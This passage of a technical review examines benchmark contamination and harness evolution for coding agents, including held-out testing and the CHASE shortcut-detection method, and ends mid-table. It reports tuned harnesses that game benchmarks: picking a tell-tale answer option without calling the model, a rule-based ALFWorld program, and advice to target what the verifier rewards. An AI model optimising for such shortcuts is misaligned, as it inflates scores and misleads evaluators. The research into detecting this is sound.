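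In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are differently worded items that teach a model enough to solve the test item. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming-contest benchmark and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

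Structural copies can be even harder to find. For example, a training task could require the same NumPy 2 repair as `build-cython-ext`, but in a different package that breaks in the same places, with different file names and tests. The two tasks would share little wording, but nearly the same edits would fix both.

*CalibForge* (2026) looks for such copies by replacing file paths, web addresses and numbers with placeholders, then comparing instructions and test code. It also checks for shared output locations and test functions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also compares tasks by meaning, and found no copies among the 190 pairs it reviewed. However, text searches selected those pairs, and they could have missed a copy written in entirely different words.

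Even a search that found every training task resembling the benchmark would not settle which ones count as contamination. A single task that breaks in the same places as `build-cython-ext` is close to a leaked answer, but training on a thousand varied NumPy 2 repairs would teach a useful skill. Developers therefore also need to measure what the model can do after training.

### Measuring on a different benchmark

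Holding back some of a benchmark's tasks is not enough to detect overfitting to it. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the half they had held back. Accuracy stayed near 28% on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is only weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because the model was close to guessing. When they used MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the gain did carry over to a similar set, HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

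A stronger test is to train on one set of tasks and measure on a benchmark with a different source, format and grader. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, did this with seven models that had gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified after other teams trained them on bug-fixing runs. They tested the models on contest problems and on writing, completing and repairing single methods in Django, SWE-bench Verified's largest source of tasks. Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in the other ten. If each comparison were a coin toss, 18 or more falls would occur about 9% of the time, so the result suggests that the gains did not transfer, rather than that the training made the models worse in general. But the models had to answer in one step without tools, so the tests could not detect any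 improvement in using tools.

Much of what such training teaches may be tool use. Xie and colleagues trained a small model on 500 runs in which the agent only had to find a function and write a comment in it. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.8% to 12.8%, slightly more than the 10.6% it reached with 491 runs of actual bug fixing. Most of the benefit disappeared when they changed the runs so that the agent described its plan in a message instead of editing the file. Searching a repository and editing a file are real skills, but narrow training can damage others. After bug-fixing practice on one dataset, a larger model's score rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 9.0% to 2.8% on a benchmark for writing tests.

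Ivison and colleagues found broader transfer from reinforcement learning on 13,565 synthetic terminal tasks. Their 9-billion-parameter model gained 9.1 points on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 72.2% to 93.3% with access to a terminal, which a habit suited only to Terminal-Bench would not explain. The AIME score rose partly because the model had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems.

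Some of the improvement depended on the harness. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the model gained 16.2 points in the harness used for training and between 8.2 and 13.7 points in three others. The 16.2-point gain is probably a little too high, because the researchers selected the model version that scored best on that benchmark. The same training raised a stronger 27-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so these results may not carry over to leading models.

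### The cross-benchmark transfer study

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on six benchmarks. All three work at Surge AI, which supplied the tasks and sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

They used 1,000 repository tasks in the format of SWE-bench, followed by 700 terminal tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench. Experts wrote the tasks and their hidden checks. One model trained on both sets, so the study can't show which set produced which gain. The reward for an attempt was

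R = g × (target checks passed / all target checks)

where g is 1 if the agent broke none of the existing behaviour covered by tests, and 0 otherwise. An agent that passed three of 12 target checks scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke an old feature scored zero.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) | Main difference from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
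| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) | Larger features |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) | New harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) | Harder tasks, internet access |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) | Harder tasks, internet access |
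| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) | Jobs lasting hours, new harness |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of version 3, so Mehta and colleagues counted the two as one when they pooled the results. The average gain was 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two later versions of Terminal-Bench came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so the training tasks can't be copied from these four benchmarks. For the two older benchmarks, readers have to rely on the authors' statement that no training task overlaps with a test task, and the paper does not describe how they checked.

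The evidence for transfer between harnesses is weaker. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon used harnesses that were absent from training. On SWE-Marathon, the number of solved tasks rose from one to five. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mehta and colleagues took the original model's score from an outside tester instead of running the model themselves. When they did run it on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5% instead of the published 31.0%, so a change of test setup alone can move a score by several points.

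They attribute the gains to more thorough work. The original model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the target checks. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed them all. This explanation is plausible, but they mainly read pairs of runs where the original model had failed and the trained one had succeeded. Pairs where only the original model had succeeded might have revealed habits that training had made worse.

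### A smaller gain in Rufus-Air

Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air in eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's model. The coding-agent stage used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 terminal and repository tasks, with a reward of 1 if all the tests passed and 0 otherwise. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6% to 67.8%, a gain of 11 tasks out of 500, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 38.76% to 40.17%, a gain of little more than one task out of 89.

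Two more stages followed, one on web search and one on the quality of written answers. The released model's score on SWE-bench Verified was back at 65.6%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had risen to 42.7%. The Terminal-Bench score rose more during these two stages, which included no terminal tasks, than during the coding stage, so the small changes in the coding stage may be mostly noise. The coding stage was also short, and the model had already imitated more than half a million samples of coding-agent work in its first stage. The Rufus-Air results therefore provide little evidence about what longer training of this kind could achieve.

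### What a gain on another benchmark rules out

If a model improves on tasks that appeared after its training data was collected, the gain cannot come from copies of those tasks in the data. If it also improves in an unfamiliar harness, the training taught it more than one reply format. Both gains could still come from habits that suit many benchmarks. The Surge AI tasks, like many benchmark tasks, came with detailed written requirements and hidden checks. A model that learns to satisfy every written requirement may still do badly when a user's request is vague and it should ask a question.

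Real improvement on other benchmarks also doesn't show that the score on the original benchmark is free of overfitting, because the same training can teach a model both a general skill and a benchmark-specific habit. Subtracting one gain from the other doesn't separate the two effects, since a point may be easier to gain on one benchmark than on another. A better comparison would give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on tasks unlike the benchmark. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier study by their group that comes close to this. Training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a weaker model from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. That 5.8-point gain is slightly larger than the 4.7 points Kimi gained from coding tasks, although the two are hard to compare because the starting models differ.

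## Tuning the harness on the test tasks

Developers can also fit an agent to a benchmark through its harness, as in the earlier example of a prompt that names the file to edit in `build-cython-ext`. They read the failed runs, edit the prompts, tools or control logic, and run the same tasks again. An edit may repair a defect, such as a crash when a command prints too much text, or it may help only on the task that prompted it. The score rises in both cases, so a developer who just keeps the best-scoring version can't tell which kind of edit raised it.

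Engineers were already tuning harnesses by hand on Terminal-Bench in 2025. In 2026 researchers began giving the job to AI agents, an approach they call harness evolution. The agents can read far more logs than engineers can and try dozens of harnesses in a few hours.

### The loop and how it picks a winner

Harness evolution needs a starting harness, a set of tuning tasks and an optimiser, which is a second agent that edits the first agent's harness. A typical loop has four steps:

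1. Run the agent with the current harness on every tuning task, once or several times.
2. Give the optimiser the logs and, usually, the test results.
3. Let the optimiser diagnose the failures and write a new version of the harness.
4. After K rounds, return the version with the highest score.

With n tasks and m attempts at each, the score of the harness hₖ from round k is

R̄(hₖ) = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

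where rᵢⱼ is 1 if attempt j on task i passed the tests and 0 if it failed. The loop returns the hₖ with the largest R̄.

This rule favours luck as well as quality. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) models a harness's measured score as its true value plus an error. The version with the highest score tends to have a favourable error, which statisticians call the optimiser's curse. Suppose an optimiser produces ten equally good harnesses, and the agent attempts each of 89 tasks twice with each harness. If the agent has a 50% chance of passing each attempt on a third of the tasks, and always passes or always fails each of the others, each harness's score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The highest-scoring harness will then score about 3.4 points above its true value on average.

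### Two systems that reported scores on their tuning tasks

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harness with one tool, a command shell. Its system, AHE, lets the optimiser change the prompt, tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps, for example to check the work before the agent stops). For every edit, the optimiser must record which tasks the edit should fix and which it might break. After the next run, AHE compares these predictions with the results and undoes edits that did not work. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, five times the rate for random guesses, but the optimiser predicted only 11% of the tasks its edits broke.

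Ten rounds of harness tuning with GPT-5.4 raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Lin and colleagues used all 89 tasks for both tuning and the final score. They reported the best configuration from the tuning campaign, so part of the 7.3-point gain may be due to the kind of luck described above.

They argue that the harness contains "general engineering experience rather than benchmark-specific tuning" because it raised the scores of three other companies' models by 5.1 to 10.1 points and worked on SWE-bench Verified without further changes. The first test used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, so it can't rule out task-specific tuning, because a note about how to solve a task can help any model that is given it. The second test used new tasks, and the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500. The agent also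 used 12% fewer tokens than with the starting harness, so some of the tuning may have made it more efficient on new tasks without making it much more successful.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives its optimiser, Claude Code, the source code, scores and full logs of every earlier harness, and lets it choose what to read. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. When a developer cares about cost as well as accuracy, Meta-Harness returns a Pareto frontier, the harnesses that no other candidate beats on one measure without being worse on the other.

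On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the winning harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from. It scored 37.6% with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, against 35.5% for the best published competitor. These leads amount to about two tasks each, so a few edits that each help with a single task could account for them.

Lee and colleagues state that they searched and measured on the same 89 tasks. They call this standard practice on a benchmark where several teams already tune by hand, and argue that 89 tasks are too few and too expensive to split. They also inspected the harness and searched its code for text copied from particular tasks. That check would find a task's name or file path, but not a generally worded rule that happens to help with one task. Their reasons for using all the tasks in the search are reasonable, but the resulting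 score still isn't an estimate of performance on new tasks. In their mathematics experiments, they did test on held-out problems, and the tuned harness beat an agent without access to solved examples by 4.7 points and a standard search method by 1.3.

### Harness evolution against repeated attempts

Neither team had tested whether the same computing budget would help more if used for something other than tuning the harness, or whether the tuned harness helps on Terminal-Bench tasks that were not used to tune it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method was allowed five attempts per task and started from the same harness, which had a single shell tool. All results are averages of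 two runs.

In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts and submits one. In sequential refinement, it makes five attempts in a row and sees a summary of the previous attempt before each new one. For harness evolution, Wang and colleagues ran AHE for five rounds, with one attempt per task in each round. They switched off a component that looks up public harnesses, because it could import one already tuned to the benchmark. They also tried "harness scaling", which builds a separate harness for each task and revises it after every attempt.

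| Method | Mean score without tests | Mean score with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Without tests, the optimiser had to judge from the logs alone what had gone wrong, and harness evolution slightly lowered the average score. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. With test results, harness evolution raised the average by 2.1 points, while parallel sampling raised it by 14.4.

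The 82.0% for parallel sampling is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five attempts, because the tests were also used to choose which attempt to submit. Wang and colleagues list it as pass@1. When they count the attempts made during harness evolution in the same way, evolution reaches 79.0%, and the gap shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0. Most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where sampling led by 9.5 points. The two methods were within about two points of each other on Claude, where sampling led, and on GPT-5.4, where evolution led.

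A user with a new task has no hidden tests for picking the best attempt. The more relevant score for that user is the 72.3% that parallel sampling reached when the model chose among its own attempts, which is still 4.1 points above a single attempt. But sampling requires five attempts on every future task, while a tuned harness needs only one. A harness that added two points on all future work could easily justify the tuning. The case for harness evolution therefore depends on whether the gain carries over to new tasks.

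To find out, Wang and colleagues divided the 89 tasks into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On those 34, Claude's score rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4's stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The mean across the three models was 63.2% before and after tuning.

### Whether the result shows "severe overfitting"

Wang and colleagues' results support a milder conclusion than the one they draw, which is that current methods "appear prone to severe overfitting to the training tasks, especially for weaker models". Overfitting requires a gain on the tuning tasks that fails to appear elsewhere, and when they tuned on all 89 tasks, the average gain was only 2.1 points. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, gained 0.5 points, so it had almost no gain to lose on new tasks.

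Even the 2.1-point average benefit of harness evolution is hard to distinguish from noise. With the unchanged starting harness, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in another, a larger difference of 2.5 points.

The held-out result is uncertain for the same reason. With two attempts at each of 34 tasks, Claude's 1.2-point gain is about one extra success in 68 attempts. If a third of the tasks are again coin flips, the standard error of a before-and-after difference is about 5 points for one model and 3 points for the mean of three models. A measured change of zero is then compatible with a true gain or loss of 5 points. The choice of these 34 tasks also adds uncertainty.

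The paper's strongest sign of overfitting comes from a longer run with Claude. After ten rounds in which the optimiser tuned on the full set, Claude's score on that set rose 5.1 points. In the split experiment, its score on the 34 held-out tasks fell 0.3 points. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the result comes from one model and has the same wide margin of error.

Wang and colleagues also read the edits and concluded that most of them stored fixes for particular failures. For a task that involves counting a dataset's tokens, the optimiser wrote facts about that dataset into the prompt, along with a rule to process two of its fields separately. But the examples they print come from harness scaling, which is supposed to adapt to one task at a time. The edits they describe from harness evolution are more general, such as reminders to produce the required files early and to copy fragile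 data before changing it. Rules like these may fail to raise the score because a strong model already follows them.

They suggest a similar explanation themselves: on Terminal-Bench, a shell and a short prompt may be enough for most of the tasks that a model can solve at all. In unfamiliar video games, where an agent can benefit from building its own tools, letting it revise its harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 out of 100. The agent adapted its harness to each game separately, so the experiment shows that harness changes can raise scores substantially, but not whether those changes transfer.

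### Tuning gains that carried over

The clearest evidence of transfer within one benchmark comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*. They tuned on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and held out the other 450 as a final test set, 13 times the size of Wang's. They compared AHE with their own system, HarnessCompass, using GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off.

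HarnessCompass instructs the optimiser not to make edits that mention a task, a test or a private name from the code under repair, or to add code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. Every rule the optimiser writes must include a condition that the agent can check on a task it has never seen. For example, the optimiser may write that the agent should repair a shared function when it passes a wrong value to several callers, but may not write "extend this function to accept format Q". HarnessCompass also asks the agent where the harness hindered it. It tunes the harness's instructions and executable parts separately, then merges them.

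Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 20 tuning tasks and 66 held-out tasks, using the model MiniMax-M3. One optimiser worked in the standard loop. The other also kept a document of assumptions about the agent and the tasks, and corrected it after every round.

| System | Tuning tasks | Gain on tuning tasks | Held-out tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
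| Standard loop | 20, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 points | 66 | −0.7 points |
| Loop with written beliefs | 20, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.0 points | 66 | 1.5 points |
| AHE | 50, SWE-bench Verified | 9.0 points | 450 | 3.1 points |
| HarnessCompass | 50, SWE-bench Verified | 12.0 points | 450 | 8.8 points |

In all four cases the gain was larger on the tuning tasks. About a third of AHE's gain carried over to new tasks, compared with nearly three quarters of HarnessCompass's. Even if the scores before and after tuning came from separate samples of 450 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain HarnessCompass's 8.8-point gain, though it could explain AHE's 3.1-point gain. On Terminal-Bench, 1.5 points is one task out of 66.

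Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their system one at a time. With only the ban on task-specific edits, the agent scored 62.0% on the tuning tasks and 58.4% on the held-out ones. When they added the agent's own feedback, the tuning score rose to 66.0% but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. A developer who looked only at the 50 tuning tasks would have chosen the second version, even though it did worse on the held-out tasks. Adding separate tuning and merging then raised the held-out score to 60.4%.

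The finished harness also raised the score of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 held-out tasks. This is a better test of transfer between models than Lin's, because both the model and the tasks were new. The gains may still be smaller in normal use. GPT-5.4 began at 51.6% on the held-out tasks because it was working without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on and a similarly simple harness, Lin's team measured 75.2% on the whole benchmark. Some of the new instructions may substitute for that reasoning. Since both groups of tasks come from the same Python projects and use the same kind of tests, the split also can't expose a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark.

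### Tuning on several benchmarks at once

Tuning a harness on several benchmarks together can discourage benchmark-specific edits. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used five, covering terminal work, code repair, office documents, banking conversations and a simulated personal assistant. Each of five rounds used 12 new tuning tasks from every benchmark, so the agent never tuned on the same task twice. The same model solved the tasks and edited the harness, starting from a 49-line program. Xu also limited how many lines each round could add, because harnesses in early trials had filled up with rules that applied only to individual tasks.

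On held-out tasks from the five benchmarks, the average score rose by 5.3 points for GLM-5.3 (95% interval 1.4 to 9.1) and 5.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol (1.5 to 8.6). It rose by 1.9 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, with an interval that includes zero. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 9.2 points because its edits deleted so much conversation history that the agent no longer had the users' requests. Xu accepted any new harness that ran without crashing. Keeping the best version instead might have prevented Luna's drop.

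The largest gains were on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 66.7% to 84.7% on 29 held-out tasks. Wang's team found a flat result on the same benchmark. The studies used different models, but their different starting harnesses may explain more of the gap. Xu's starting harness had no limit on how long a command could run or how much text it could return, so 4% to 7% of runs ended in an error. GPT-5.6 Sol's gains came almost entirely from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. Codex, which already handles such problems, scored 78.2% on the same 29 tasks and was about level with the tuned harness across all five benchmarks.

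Results on five further benchmarks support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose by 12.5 points, but most of the gain came from a search benchmark where the starting harness had crashed on 65 of 100 tasks because of overlong output. After tuning, the agent answered 57 of those 65 correctly. Scores on the other four benchmarks rose by an average of 1.6 points, which could be chance. Harness tuning can therefore transfer very well when it fixes a common defect, but may add little once the harness works properly.

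### From three seed tasks to unrelated work

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how the gain from tuning a harness changes as tasks become less similar to those used for tuning. Each task takes hours and requires the agent to improve a program or model as far as it can. Scores run from 0 to 1, based on how the result compares with the starting version and an expert's solution. They started with Meituan's model LongCat-2.0 in the Claude Code harness and had Claude Opus 4.8 tune that harness for four rounds on three seed tasks, all about making computer systems faster.

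With the finished harness, LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on the three seed tasks and by 0.06 on the other tasks in the same category. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 on that category with the same harness. Li and colleagues found no clear gain on unrelated work, such as training models, solving puzzles and programming graphics chips.

The tuned harness didn't contain solutions to the seed tasks. Its main additions were instructions to work out what the verifier rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and save the best verified result before taking risks. Their measured benefit faded outside one category, even though the advice sounds suited to almost any long project. A developer can't judge how far an edit will transfer by reading it. Three tasks are a very small sample, so the 0.12 may overstate the gain even on the seeds, and the fall from 0.12 to 0.06 is only a rough estimate of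 how much of the gain was specific to them.

### How much of a score depends on the harness

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated how much harnesses matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 143 leaderboard entries with 62,682 attempts. The method treats an agent's ability as a sum of three parts:

log(P / (1 − P)) = model + harness + pair − difficulty

Here P is the chance that the agent solves a given task, and "pair" is the extra benefit or harm from combining a particular model with a particular harness. Differences between models accounted for 88% of the variation in ability (interval 82–93%), differences between harnesses for 8% (4–14%), and the pairing for 4% (2–6%). On SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, but they come from only 35 entries, because most models on that leaderboard appear with only one harness.

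A harness can change a score by more than 8%, even though harnesses account for only 8% of the variation. By Bulut's estimates, if an average agent solves a task half the time, a model one standard deviation better than average would raise that to about 82%, and a harness one standard deviation better would raise it to about 62%. In the leaderboard results that Lee's team collected, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 81.8% depending on the harness, although the team could not reproduce the top score from that harness's public code. The model's share of the variation is so large partly because the leaderboard mixes weak and strong models. Among the few best models, whose abilities are closer together, the harness probably affects the ranking more.

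The harness's share includes sound engineering as well as tuning to the 89 tasks, and leaderboard data can't separate the two. Teams also choose which model to pair with which harness, so the shares describe the entries on the leaderboard, not what would happen if harnesses were assigned at random.

### Measuring a tuned harness fairly

A developer who wants to know whether tuning has worked should divide the tasks into three groups before reading any failed runs. The optimiser learns from the first group, the second is for choosing between versions if the optimiser produces several, and the third provides the final score. On a benchmark with 89 tasks the third group will be small, but repeated attempts make its score more precise. Under the coin-flip assumption used above, making ten attempts instead of two at each of 34 tasks would cut the standard error for one model from about 5 points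 to 2.2. More attempts can't make up for an unusual selection of tasks, so a second benchmark is worth the expense where one exists.

The comparison also needs a matched budget. In each of its ten rounds, AHE made at least two attempts at each of 89 tasks. That is at least 1,780 attempts, enough to try every task 20 times with the original harness. A fair report would give each harness's score with one attempt per task, and the original harness's score when it uses the tuning budget for repeated attempts and the model picks the answer without seeing the tests. Both harnesses need the same time limits, since changing the limits alone can alter the score.

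Before the final test, the developer should freeze the whole harness, including any memory files the agent can update as it works, and then run the test only once. If the developer edits the harness again after a disappointing result, the held-out tasks have become tuning tasks. Even careful researchers find this hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues disclose that they first tried a different division of Terminal-Bench, on which neither optimiser improved the held-out score. They then selected 20 tuning tasks with more consistent results, and the 1.5-point gain in the table comes from that second attempt.

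## Shortcuts shared by every task in a benchmark

A harness rule can be fitted to a benchmark's file layout, formats or tool output. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule a benchmark-wide shortcut. Holding out some of the benchmark's tasks, as Wang and colleagues did with Terminal-Bench, can't expose the shortcut because the held-out tasks share those features.

The idea predates agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller and the two shapes tend to appear in different places, so the network can classify them by shape, number of white pixels or location. Testing it on pictures made in the same way can't show which rule it uses, but randomising the objects' sizes would expose pixel counting. For agents, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposes that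 the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from those used in development.

### Shortcuts that passed a held-out test

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) reports several such shortcuts in tuned harnesses. One came from LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option making this claim was the right answer in all 21, and in all 53 held-out questions where it appeared. Three tuning systems found the pattern. For one small model, the tuned harness picked this option without calling the model. It scored 60% on the held-out questions, but only 31% on those that lacked the option.

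In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, tuning turned a harness into a 503-line program that never called the model. The program solved every tuning game and 93.3% of the held-out games, which included kinds of chore absent from the tuning games. The optimiser, Claude Opus 4.8, had written rules for those chores too, perhaps because it already knew the benchmark.

The effect was much smaller in coding. On 48 tuning tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one harness warned the model whenever its patch added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more. The warning suits a benchmark of short repairs, so it would also help on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. When Ding and colleagues disabled it, the harness lost 23% of its gain, or about three tasks. They found no overfitting in the other four coding harnesses with significant gains. But two of those four did worse than the starting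 harness on held-out tasks, so the search for suspicious rules probably missed something.

### A shortcut or a useful adaptation

A harness should adapt to its work, so a rule that fits a benchmark is not always a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues separate useful adaptations from shortcuts by whether they address something that solving the task requires. Their main example is OfficeQA Full, a set of 246 questions about 697 documents from the US Treasury Bulletin. Of these questions, 58.1% mention a scale such as millions, and an agent that confuses thousands with millions will get the answer wrong. Telling the agent to keep an explicit unit with every number is therefore a useful adaptation.

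The documents also have a regular layout. A table begins on the next non-blank line after 95.2% of unit statements, such as "in millions of dollars". A harness could exploit this by telling the model to look for the unit just before the table. Zhu and colleagues count that as a shortcut, because the rule depends on where this release of the text happens to put the unit. For a harness that starts from a table, the 95.2% overstates how well the rule would work, because only 67.6% of tables have a unit statement before them.

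Their other examples show how a change to the protocol can separate the two kinds of rule:

| Setting | Useful adaptation | Shortcut | Change that removes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Write the answer in the form the scorer reads | Prefer option C because it is often right | Shuffle the options |
| Code repair | Learn the project's test framework | Read the later fix in the repository's history | Remove later commits |
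| Document questions | Keep a unit with every number | Expect the unit just before the table | Move the unit |

### How CHASE searches for shortcuts

If developers knew every shortcut in a benchmark, they could remove them all before tuning. Since they don't, Zhu and colleagues use a second AI agent to look for them. Their method, Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution (CHASE), repeats these steps, here with the numbers for OfficeQA:

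1. The optimiser edits the harness to raise its score on 49 tuning questions.
2. A second agent, the Challenger, reads the new harness and its logs from another 49 questions. It proposes eight changes to the protocol that might remove the harness's gain.
3. Software checks that each change leaves the task itself alone. CHASE then runs up to two of the surviving changes on the Challenger's questions and picks the more damaging one.
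4. CHASE tests that change on 24 fresh questions. If the harness loses at least 7.5 points of its gain, the change goes into an archive.
5. In later rounds, CHASE rejects any harness that loses more than 5 points of its gain under an archived change.

After three rounds CHASE freezes the best harness that meets this limit and tests it on 76 sealed questions.

To pass the checks in step 3, a change must keep the same questions, answers, documents, tools, resource limits and scoring. It must also follow one rule for all tasks, without reference to particular questions or answers, and give the same result each time. For coding tasks, the gold patch must still pass all the required tests.

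### The measure of lost gain

Changing the protocol can make a benchmark harder for any agent, so a lower score alone doesn't reveal a shortcut. CHASE instead compares the tuned harness H with the initial harness H₀ under both protocols. If R is the score on the released benchmark and R_b the score after protocol change b, then

G = R(H) − R(H₀)

G_b = R_b(H) − R_b(H₀)

lost gain = G − G_b

Suppose the initial harness scores 60% and the tuned one 72%, a gain of 12 points. After the protocol change they score 55% and 59%, a gain of 4 points, so the lost gain is 8 points. The tuned harness's score fell by 13 points, but the measure excludes 5 of those because the initial harness also fell by 5. A negative lost gain means the gain grew after the change.

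The 5-point limit in step 5 is loose when gains are small. The final OfficeQA harness beat the initial one by 0.9 points on the sealed questions. Zhu and colleagues then reversed the order of the data columns in tables, a change that was new to CHASE, and the two harnesses scored the same. The final harness had lost its whole gain but still met the limit.

### Results with known shortcuts

The strongest evidence for CHASE comes from Syn-Ledger, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built with known shortcuts. Each of its 320 tasks requires a calculation from 12 short ledgers, only two of which contain the necessary amounts. In the released version, five features each favour those two ledgers 7/8 of the time: shorter file names, shallower folders, earlier positions in search results, the relevant record on the first page, and one particular table format. In the neutral version, none of these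 features helps identify them.

Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a method that compares failed runs with verified successful ones and accepts an edit only after checking for leaked task details and for losses on recent tasks. They gave HarnessEvolve three passes over the training tasks instead of its usual 20, which may have weakened it. They ran each harness three times on each of 208 sealed tasks, for 624 runs per harness.

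| Harness | Released version | Neutral version | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.89% | 15.22% | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 8.65 points |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | −17.79 points |

On the neutral version, CHASE succeeded in 239 runs and HarnessEvolve in 114. The 95% interval for the difference is 14.7 to 25.5 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The pattern is the same in odds, a useful check because percentage points could mislead when overall scores change so much. HarnessEvolve multiplied the initial harness's odds of success by 3.2 on the released version but only 1.2 on the neutral one. CHASE multiplied them by 1.5 on the released version and 3.5 on the neutral one.

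The initial harness also fell by 67 points, although nobody had tuned it, so even an agent with no special rules evidently benefits when the right ledgers come first. The neutral version may also be harder because the agent can open files only six times per task and sees half a ledger each time, which makes it more likely to run out of attempts when the records it needs are further down. Some of CHASE's advantage may come from using those six attempts better.

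It is also unclear how much the Challenger contributed. Another system in the comparison chose its harnesses by their scores on the neutral version, which should have been a great advantage, but it reached only 32.69%. HarnessCompass's ban on task-specific edits may have held that system back, since CHASE did not work under the ban. Testing CHASE's optimiser with neither the ban nor the Challenger would have shown what the Challenger added, but Zhu and colleagues did not run that test.

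### The coding result, counted in runs

For coding, Zhu and colleagues used the 51 hardest tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. They kept 21 tasks for the final test and ran each one five times, for a total of 105 runs per harness and protocol. The protocol change put tags around the issue text and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output, without removing any information.

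| Harness | Original protocol | Changed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 59 of 105 runs (56.19%) | 60 of 105 (57.14%) |
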